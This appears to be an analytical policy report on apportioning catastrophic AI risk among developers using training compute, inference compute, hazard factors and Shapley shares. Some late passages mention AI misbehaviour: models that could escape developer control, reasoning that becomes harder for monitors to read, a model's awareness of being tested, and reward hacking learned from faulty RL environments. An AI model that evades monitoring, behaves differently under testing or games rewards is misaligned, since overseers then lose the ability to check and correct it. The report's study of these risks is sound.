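AISI's later tests included The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. On shorter hacking tasks, a larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the past year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If task length doubles every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, it doubles about every 2.9 months with the larger one.

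Longer tasks take more tokens, so a large token budget isn't necessarily excessive. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising inference costs. Models are taking on larger tasks, and they may also be spending more on compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. By comparison, fourteen hours of an expert's time would cost $1,400 at an assumed $100 an hour.

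McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on other subjects. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the usual level:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
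| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because the usual budgets were already large and the increases were less than twofold. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25%. HealthBench is a real exception, since a budget 600 times larger barely improved performance. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit.

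The mathematics result rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous, since models could submit up to 999 answers and needed only one to be correct. In half of the runs, they received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The curves therefore describe what a persistent user who can check answers could get from a model, which is more than most users get. That is a reasonable standard for catastrophic risk, because a serious attacker would also be persistent.

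### The exchange rate between inference and training

If extra inference can make up for less training, an analyst needs to know the rate. Villalobos and Atkinson, two researchers at Epoch AI, estimated it in 2023 from experiments with language models, image models and a board game:

| Kind of task | Saving in training compute | Increase in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10× | 10–100× |
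| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | about 100× | 100–1,000× |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check, such as code and formal proofs | 1,000–10,000× | 100,000–1,000,000× |

Spending more compute when a model runs doesn't make up for less training on tasks that need particular facts or very specific skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. A model that never learned a fact can't work it out by thinking for longer. Even where the trade works, it has limits. In the board game Hex, it disappeared as the models approached perfect play. Combining techniques can save only a factor of perhaps 100 to 1,000 in training compute, because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

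The estimates predate reasoning models, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found a similar rate with newer models. To score 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, models with about 10²⁴ FLOP of training needed 1.6 million tokens, and models with ten times as much training needed 111,300. The paper reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but those token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

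The difference in operations is smaller still. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, the larger models use 3.2 times as many operations per token, so the smaller ones used only about 4.5 times as much inference compute. That would make inference a better substitute for training compute than Villalobos and Atkinson thought. However, the comparison groups models by training compute, regardless of age. If the best small models are newer than the large ones, better methods may explain part of the apparent effect of longer reasoning.

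Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* says that 10 times the inference compute often helps as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. Villalobos and Atkinson's work is one of its two sources, so this isn't independent support. The rate for RL may be different. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, observed in OpenAI's charts for o1 that a hundredfold increase in inference compute took the model from about 20% to 80% on a mathematics contest, while the same increase in RL compute took it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from inference. Epoch AI discusses Ord's observation but is wary of this conclusion, partly because the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis.

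Inference compute is generally a worse substitute for training compute on harder tasks. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which generating more answers beats more training only when the task is easy enough and the system that scores the answers is good. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open OpenAI models released on the same day, one with nine times the training compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a difficult test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which was easier.

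### One formula for training and inference

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of compute in one measure of capability:

C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

Here C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights. OOM stands for "order of magnitude", a factor of ten. They call the formula "straightforward, albeit imperfect" and don't fit the weights to data. When comparing capabilities, C_inf should be the compute used on one task, because a total for all customers would make a model look more capable whenever it gained a customer.

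With logarithms to base 10 and a set to 1, b is the number of orders of magnitude of training that one order of magnitude of inference replaces. Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for most language tasks corresponds to a b between 0.5 and 1. Suppose model X took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses 10¹⁷ on a task, while model Y took 10²⁵ to train and uses 10¹⁹ on the same task:

| Weight on inference | X | Y |
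|---|---|---|
| b = 1/3 | 26 + 5.7 = 31.7 | 25 + 6.3 = 31.3 |
| b = 1/2 | 26 + 8.5 = 34.5 | 25 + 9.5 = 34.5 |
| b = 1 | 26 + 17 = 43 | 25 + 19 = 44 |

X ranks higher with the lowest weight, Y ranks higher with the highest, and they tie in between. An analyst who doesn't know b to within a factor of two can't rank these models.

The formula also sets no limit on how far inference compute can make up for less training compute. With b at 1/2, a model trained with 10²² FLOP would match X by using 10²⁵ FLOP on one task, a thousand times its training compute. According to Epoch AI, this substitution works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. The formula also assumes that ten times the inference compute adds the same amount to every model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues found instead that newer models usually did more with a large inference budget, mainly by solving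 harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

Logarithmic scores can't be turned directly into shares. The logarithms of the training compute of developers A, B, C and D run from 26.7 down to 25.7, so each developer would get about a quarter of the total, although A used ten times as much compute as D. The analyst has to undo the logarithm first. With a set to 1, developer i's adjusted compute is

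Cᵢ × (xᵢ / x₀)ᵇ

where Cᵢ is its training compute, xᵢ is the inference compute its model uses on a task, and x₀ is a reference amount that is the same for everyone.

### No duties based on inference

No law adjusts for inference compute. Ansari reviewed the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's voluntary code for frontier AI, and found that none attaches any obligation to inference. The same is true of California's SB 53, which the review doesn't cover. SB 53 requires developers to report on internal use, but that duty doesn't depend on the amount of inference.

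Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways to stay below a threshold, of which only heavy use of inference requires no further training. In Ansari's example, a system might reach a capability with 10²⁴ FLOP of training instead of the usual 10²⁶ by using more compute when it runs. This is possible at the rates Villalobos and Atkinson give for trading training compute for inference compute, but on reasoning tasks it would take 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute.

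A threshold for inference would be hard to apply because a developer can't know before release how much compute a customer will use on one task. Accounting for inference during testing is more practical. If a law uses training compute to select models for testing, evaluators can test those models with large inference budgets, as AISI now does, and see whether the results are still rising when the budget runs out. A model below the training threshold would still escape this testing. Ansari also lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference directly. The technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use, but none of the 20 is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself.

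### Whose inference it is

A developer does its own training, but another company often runs the model, and a third party may decide how long it runs. A customer of A might pay for 50 million tokens on a task that A expected to take 50,000. If A has published its model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run the model for that long without A knowing. Adding all of this inference to A's numerator would make its share depend mostly on how widely people use its models, and would attribute to A compute that it neither bought nor controlled.

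Leaving out inference compute affects the shares only if some models run with larger budgets than others, or gain more from them. If users can run every developer's model with the same budget, the factor (xᵢ / x₀)ᵇ is the same for everyone and cancels out of the shares, just as algorithmic progress does when every developer has it.

The case for counting inference is clearest when a developer uses its own models for research. The developer pays for that compute, decides how to use it and keeps the results, which go into its next models. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* similarly distinguishes inference that serves a request from inference that produces training data. The attempts that a model generates during RL already count as training.

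Developers may also use the most compute per answer when they run models internally. Villalobos and Atkinson pointed out that a company serving millions of people wants to limit the compute used for each answer, but can use much more when it runs the same model for its own researchers. The public may therefore never use the most capable version of a model.

This kind of use already appears to matter. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's rate of progress has about doubled, an acceleration that METR attributes mostly to AI, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Outsiders can't check this closely. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could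 help competitors.

The table shows how much these choices matter for the four invented developers. In the second and third rows, D's models use 100 times as much inference per task as the other developers' models. In the last row, the developers also use inference for their own research: A uses 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, B uses 5 × 10²⁶, and C and D use 0.5 × 10²⁶ each.

| What the share counts | A | B | C | D |
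|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone, or any equal budget per task | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| Training adjusted for D's larger budget, b = 1/2 | 34% | 21% | 10% | 34% |
| Training adjusted for D's larger budget, b = 1 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 84% |
| Training plus inference for the developer's own research | 35% | 47% | 12% | 6% |

The adjusted figures for D are too uncertain to use because they depend heavily on b. The method in the last row is the better way to include inference because it requires only a count of operations, not an exchange rate, but developers rarely publish that count. An analyst who starts from R&D compute should also check whether the total already includes the models' research work, to avoid counting it twice.

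### How far training sets the curve

One reply is that training compute is still the right thing to count, because training determines what a model can do with more inference. Ruiloba Portilla's data support this. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and in every period scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model AISI tested, stopped making progress at a low level even with more tokens. Newer models got further, although that may be due to better methods as well as more training compute.

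The reply is strongest when one developer has used thousands of times as much training compute as another, because on most tasks no affordable amount of inference would close that gap. It also holds when a task depends on knowledge the weaker model lacks, or when users can give both models the same inference budget.

It is weaker for the developers in a typical compute share, who are much closer together in training compute. A used ten times as much as D, and at Villalobos and Atkinson's rate D's model could match A's on most language tasks with 10 to 100 times the inference. AISI raised its budget 20-fold, and each run still cost only about $10. A's model could use a larger budget too, but that matters less if both models can already complete the task. If each can break into the same network, an attacker has little reason to care which developer used more training compute. Extra inference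 is also likely to be a good substitute for training compute in hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked.

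## Converting capability into a share of risk

Suppose an analyst knows each developer's effective compute exactly. In the example with unequal efficiency, A, B, C and D have 5 × 10²⁶, 3 × 10²⁶, 6 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, or 29%, 18%, 35% and 18% of the total. To convert these figures into shares of catastrophic risk, the analyst also has to know how steeply risk rises with effective compute and how well each developer guards against it. Dividing the risk into shares also requires the developers' individual risks to sum to the total risk, which they often don't.

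### How steeply risk rises

One formula can include both the steepness and the precautions:

rᵢ = hᵢ × Eᵢᵇ / (h₁ × E₁ᵇ + … + hₙ × Eₙᵇ)

Here rᵢ is developer i's share of the risk and Eᵢ is its effective compute. The exponent b, which is different from the weight on inference compute, sets how steeply risk rises with effective compute. The hazard per unit, hᵢ, is how much risk remains at a given level of effective compute after the developer's precautions. If all developers take equally good precautions, h cancels.

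| Assumption | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | 5 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Risk share, b = 0.5 | 27% | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| Risk share, b = 1 | 29% | 18% | 35% | 18% |
| Risk share, b = 2 | 32% | 11% | 46% | 11% |
| Risk share, b = 1 and C's hazard halved | 36% | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| Risk share, if only effective compute above 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP adds risk | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0% |

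With equal precautions, the order of the four is the same for any positive b, but C's share can be 30% or 46% depending on b. No one has measured the right value, and setting b to 1 is itself a strong assumption about danger. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues used in 2025, a lead of 0.2 points corresponds to about 3.3 times as much effective compute. A model with that lead is 1.8 times as dangerous as its rival if b is 0.5, 3.3 times as dangerous if b is 1, and 11 times as dangerous if b is 2.

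Researchers who model the risk have to assume how it changes with capability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an index that runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assigns three quarters of the danger to the second half of the index, and a small step near the end is nine times as dangerous as an equal step at the start. Gan chose that proportion to illustrate a scenario and did not estimate it from data.

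Some dangers may arise only above a certain level of capability. A model that can explain only the easier steps in making a weapon adds little to what a library offers. If risk is zero up to some threshold of effective compute and rises in proportion to the excess, then A and C account for all of it when the threshold is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and C accounts for all of it when the threshold is 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

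With a starting level, the shares of risk can also change when every developer's effective compute grows by the same factor. Without one, doubling everyone's effective compute leaves the shares in the formula unchanged, because the factor 2ᵇ cancels. But if risk still starts at 4 × 10²⁶, the doubling changes the shares of A, B, C and D from 33%, 0%, 67% and 0% to 33%, 11%, 44% and 11%. B and D now account for some of the risk, although their shares of compute haven't changed.

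Different dangers probably follow different curves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) works out separate capability thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. It proposes a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, but for biological weapons it lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack. If half of the total risk followed b = 0.5 and the other half b = 2, C's share would be 38%. But the analyst would have to estimate the size of each danger to know that the halves were equal, and using compute share was supposed to avoid such estimates.

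### Precautions and deployment

Better precautions can change the shares more than the choice of b does. Halving C's hazard lowers its share from 35% to 21%, level with B and D. Cutting the hazard to a tenth lowers the share to 5%. If C instead published its model's weights, anyone could remove the safeguards. If that doubled the hazard, C's share would rise to 52%.

When C halves its hazard, A's share rises from 29% to 36%, even though A's own hazard is unchanged. Total risk falls by 18%, but this cannot be seen from the shares alone. A developer's share can fall because it becomes safer or because its competitors become more dangerous.

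Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from a company that develops language models, lists several influences on risk that compute doesn't measure. Training data can contain harmful material, and developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests or unlearn dangerous knowledge. Risk also depends on how a model is deployed. The primer compares judging AI risk by compute to judging electrical risk by wattage, when the same wattage might go to a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. It contrasts a language model that searches a historical archive with a similar one that summarizes hospital patients' notes.

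For catastrophic risk, the important differences in deployment are probably who can use the model, what tools it can operate and whether its developer can still withdraw it. Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users, so that a regulator also catches the most widely used models. But counting users would make a model that a developer keeps for itself look almost harmless, even though such a model can speed up research and could escape the developer's control. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had deployed its strongest model only internally in November 2026. That model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2.

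Gan's model gives some idea of how much safety work might reduce risk. Each lab builds up safety knowledge, and a year of research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64%. If every lab raises the share of its compute used for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. This corresponds to cutting the hazard by about 45%, close to the halving in C's case. But Gan set the strength of safety research's effect so that the model would reproduce another group's judgement about a proposed safety regime, so these figures are not evidence about any real company's h.

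Audits might eventually supply such evidence. In September 2026, six large AI and chip companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits, as Gan describes. An auditor could find that one company's safeguards block more attacks than another's, but converting that finding into a ratio of hazards would still take expert judgement. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI research has no established process for agreeing on such judgements, unlike climate science, where an international panel reports how confident its experts are and where they disagree.

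### Why capability scores cannot be divided up

Effective compute is only a stand-in for capability, but shares calculated directly from capability scores depend on where the scale puts its zero. Suppose two developers' best models score 150 and 140 on the ECI. Dividing each score by their sum gives shares of 52% and 48%. Subtracting 130 from both scores leaves the gap between the models unchanged, but the scores become 20 and 10, and the shares become 67% and 33%.

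Neither pair of shares is more correct, because the zero point of the index is arbitrary. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, the index uses item response theory, a statistical technique for placing test-takers and test questions on one scale. In its usual form, a model's chance of succeeding at a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (S − d)))

where S is the model's score, d is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Only the difference S − d matters. If the index's makers added 50 points to every score and every difficulty, all the predictions would stay the same. Temperature in Celsius has the same property, which is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

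Calculating shares requires a quantity with a true zero, and compute has one. A developer with zero FLOP has trained nothing, and 10²⁶ FLOP is twice 5 × 10²⁵ whether the analyst counts single operations or trillions of them.

The gaps between rivals' scores are also small relative to the measurement error. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 is 3 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its own version, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. An error of a few points hardly changes the shares when scores are near 150, but it changes them a lot after the analyst subtracts 130 from each score.

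Converting scores into effective compute gives shares that don't depend on the index's zero point. If every 10 points on the index corresponds to three times as much effective compute, developers scoring 150 and 140 have effective compute in the ratio 3 to 1, so their shares are 75% and 25%. Subtracting a constant from both scores doesn't change that ratio. But the shares depend on the conversion rate, and estimates of it vary widely. For a 0.2-point lead on Ho and colleagues' scale, estimates range from a factor of 2.7 to 5.3, which gives the leader of two developers a share between 73% and 84%. These are still shares of effective compute, so the analyst needs b and h to draw any conclusion about risk.

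### Risks that do not add up

If two developers each carry an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Removing either developer lowers the risk from 19% to 10%, a fall of 9 percentage points. Neither measure adds up to the 19% total, because the two individual risks sum to 20% and the two reductions sum to 18 percentage points.

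The gap is trivial when the risks are small, since two risks of 1% combine to 1.99%, but it is large when they are high. Gan's baseline has three labs and a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs contribute equally and independently, each would carry a 37% risk on its own, which adds up to 111%. Removing one lab while the others carry on as before lowers the risk to 60%. The reductions from removing each lab alone add up to only 44 of the 75 percentage points.

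Gan deals with this by adding cumulative hazards instead of probabilities:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where P is the probability of catastrophe and H is the sum of the labs' hazards. A 10% risk corresponds to a hazard of 0.105. Two of them make 0.211, which converts back to 19%. For independent developers, the shares in the risk formula can therefore be read as shares of hazard, and they add up to 100% without any inconsistency.

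Overlap is a harder problem, and it arises even when the risks are small. Suppose a terrorist group needs one piece of knowledge to make a weapon, and two developers' models can both supply it. The risk is 10% whether one or both models are available. Removing one developer leaves the risk at 10%, so each can truthfully say that the world would be no safer without it. If an attack instead works only when the attacker combines both models, removing either developer eliminates the whole 10%, and their separate effects add up to 20 percentage points.

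There are at least three ways to divide a joint risk:

- A proportional share divides each developer's risk when it acts alone by the sum of all such risks.
- A counterfactual share starts from how far the total would fall if the developer were absent. These reductions rarely add up to the total, so the analyst has to rescale them.
- A Shapley share, which takes its name from the economist Lloyd Shapley, imagines the developers arriving one at a time. Each takes responsibility for the risk it adds on arrival, and the analyst averages this over every possible order. Shapley shares always add up to the total.

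Suppose a leading developer X would alone create a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a smaller developer Y would alone create a 10% risk. The methods give nearly the same results if the two risks are independent, but very different ones if Y's model can do nothing that X's can't, so that any catastrophe Y might cause would happen because of X anyway.

| | Independent dangers | Y's danger lies entirely within X's |
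|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 28% | 20% |
| Fall if X were absent | 18 points | 10 points |
| Fall if Y were absent | 8 points | 0 points |
| Proportional shares of X and Y | 67% and 33% | 67% and 33% |
| Counterfactual shares, rescaled | 69% and 31% | 100% and 0% |
| Shapley shares | 68% and 32% | 75% and 25% |

In the last column, X adds 20 points if it arrives first, and Y then adds nothing. If Y arrives first, it adds 10 points and X adds the other 10. The averages are 15 points for X and 5 for Y, so their shares of the risk are 75% and 25%.

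Gan uses the same averaging to divide responsibility between two causes of the AI race, the contest for commercial leadership and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. In a version of the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and a coordinated pace. The average over both orders is 44%, which implies that removing the contest second closes only about 19%. A single counterfactual would therefore have given a very different answer depending on which cause was removed first.

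The example of the four invented developers shows how much this matters for a compute share. Suppose that b is 1, precautions are equal, and each developer poses all the dangers posed by any developer with less effective compute. The total risk then equals C's risk alone, which is 6 units. All four developers pose the first 3 units, so each is responsible for 0.75 units. Only A and C pose the next 2 units, so each is responsible for 1, and only C is responsible for the last unit.

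| Way of dividing the risk | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 29% | 18% | 35% | 18% |
| Shapley, complete overlap | 29% | 12.5% | 46% | 12.5% |
| Counterfactual, complete overlap | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The counterfactual method suits a decision about whether to stop one developer, because it estimates how much risk stopping that developer would remove. It works poorly for dividing costs among developers, since two identical developers could both owe nothing for a danger they share. Shapley shares are better for dividing costs, but they require a risk estimate for every possible combination of developers, which means 15 estimates for four developers and 31 for five. A compute share is a proportional share, which is a good approximation only when the dangers from different developers are mostly separate. Frontier developers build similar models and sell them to similar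 customers, so the dangers they pose seem likely to overlap a good deal.

All of these calculations also hold the other developers' behaviour fixed. If one company closed, its rivals could hire its researchers and rent its chips, but they might also feel less pressure to hurry. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a rule binding everyone. A lab that publishes its findings immediately raises its rivals' capability as well as its own, and the risk formula would attribute much of the resulting danger to the rivals.

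### Hooker's critique and small models

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, disputes that compute is a good guide to risk. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail.

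Part of the critique concerns the link between compute and capability. Cohere's primer, which draws on Hooker's essay, points out that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Falcon used only about five times as much training compute, however, because it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. Raw compute still failed to predict capability in this case, but an exact measure of effective compute would correct the error. The primer also objects that few existing models reached the legal thresholds, which was reasonable in July 2024 but is now out of date.

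The other part concerns the link between capability and risk, which adjusting for efficiency does not address. Data, deployment and safety training all belong in h. Their effect on risk could plausibly differ by a factor of ten between a company that publishes its weights and one that guards them. If it does, even perfect figures for effective compute would give badly wrong shares of risk.

Research on small models also bears on the critique. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) used data on more than 5,000 open language models to track how large a model had to be to reach a given average score on six benchmarks. For a score of 35%, the required size fell about tenfold in a year. Puri then broke historical disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns into tasks and measured the computation that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need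 to carry them out. Most of the campaigns could run on a single older data-center chip or a high-end Apple computer. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total on eBay, would be enough for even the upper estimates.

These results are strong evidence that serious harm doesn't require much compute, but weaker evidence about catastrophes. Puri cites $2.9 billion in losses from business email scams in 2023, well over the $1 billion in California's definition of catastrophic risk. But the law requires that much damage in a single incident, and the scam losses came from many separate frauds. Puri also assumed that small models were good enough for the campaigns, and measured their size and running costs, not the compute used to train them. A small model can be trained with a lot of compute, or on a large model's output.

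Fine-tuning creates a similar difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. If someone fine-tunes an open model to help with attacks, nearly all of the compute is still the original developer's, and the person who chose to make the model dangerous has a compute share close to zero. Barnett writes that a training threshold is effective only if models below it stay non-dangerous. Compute share can still work as a measure if small models pose some danger, but only if that danger is proportional to their compute.

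### Biological models

Models trained on biological data depart most clearly from that proportion. They learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text, and scientists use them to predict or design biological molecules. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on such data, a thousandth of its threshold for other models.

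Suppose a fifth developer joins the four hypothetical developers and trains a biological model with an effective compute of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its compute share is 0.06%. If an operation on biological data were a thousand times as hazardous as an ordinary one, as a literal reading of the two thresholds would suggest, the fifth developer's share of the risk would be 37%, the largest of the five.

The order did not present that ratio as an estimate of relative danger. Biological models have typically used much less compute than language models, as the Cohere primer notes, so the government would have needed a lower threshold to cover any of them. The factor of a thousand is therefore unproven, as is the factor of one that a plain compute share assumes. Treating biological models separately is safer than choosing a factor, though the primer warns that developers could keep the proportion of biological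 data in a general model just low enough to avoid a special rule.

### Misalignment in stronger models

Even with the same precautions, h might vary with the strength of the model. In Anthropic's audit of four Claude models, misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. If stronger pretrained models are easier to align, each additional unit of effective compute carries less hazard than the one before.

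Even at face value, the effect is modest. If the largest model took 20 times as much compute as the smallest, and hazard fell by 16%, in line with the score, then with b at 1 the largest model would still be about 17 times as dangerous. But hazard may not fall in line with the score. Like a capability score, a misalignment score has no known zero, and the average could fall slightly while the rare behaviour that leads to disaster changes a lot.

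The largest model's awareness of being tested, which Kaplan concedes, could explain the pattern. Chance could too, since four scores in random order would be in descending order one time in 24. All four models came from one company and had the same post-training, so an analyst can learn little from the audit about how h differs between companies, which is the comparison needed to calculate a risk share.

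机器之心 also reports some evidence for OpenAI's opposite worry, that stronger pretraining makes models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors improve too. He is more worried about flaws in reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score by whatever means work. Some recent alignment incidents involved faulty RL environments. If these are the main source of misalignment, h depends on how carefully a company checks its environments, which neither its compute nor its capability scores would measure.

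### Where dangerous capabilities appear first

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler agree that Hooker raises relevant problems, but object that the essay neglects the purpose of thresholds. They expect other regulations to deal with some dangerous small models. Transformer calls compute a crude proxy that spares startups from testing models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Both defences rely on the claim that new dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in the largest general-purpose models and only later in smaller ones.

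Puri's data fit this claim better than they fit the title of the paper. If the size needed for a given score falls tenfold in a year, a capability that first appears in a model with a trillion parameters reaches models with 100 billion about a year later and models with 10 billion a year after that. The small models are dangerous because they catch up with what large ones could already do. (The benchmarks measure general ability, so a specific dangerous skill could spread faster or slower.)

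The claim that new capabilities appear first in the largest models is less secure when "largest" means the most training compute. OpenAI's biggest pretraining run as of early 2025 produced GPT-4.5, but o3 was more capable. Specialized biological models are another kind of exception, because they may do things that no general model has done before. It would be more accurate to say that new general capabilities appear first in the models with the most effective compute, including compute for reinforcement learning. But that is nearly true by definition, since analysts usually infer effective compute from capability.

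For a filter, the claim only has to be roughly right, because testing follows. But even if it is exactly right, it doesn't support assigning shares of risk in proportion to compute. If new dangers appear first at the frontier, the leading developer carries all of the newest risk and its followers carry none until they catch up. This matches the case in which risk starts above some level of capability, where C had 67% or 100% of the risk, rather than the case with b at 1, where it had 35%. Once the followers have caught up, their dangers overlap with the leader's, and removing any one developer would reduce the risk only a little. At Puri's rate, a developer whose models are a tenth the size of the leader's would go from carrying none of the newest risk to having the same dangers as the leader in about a year, possibly without any change in its share of compute.
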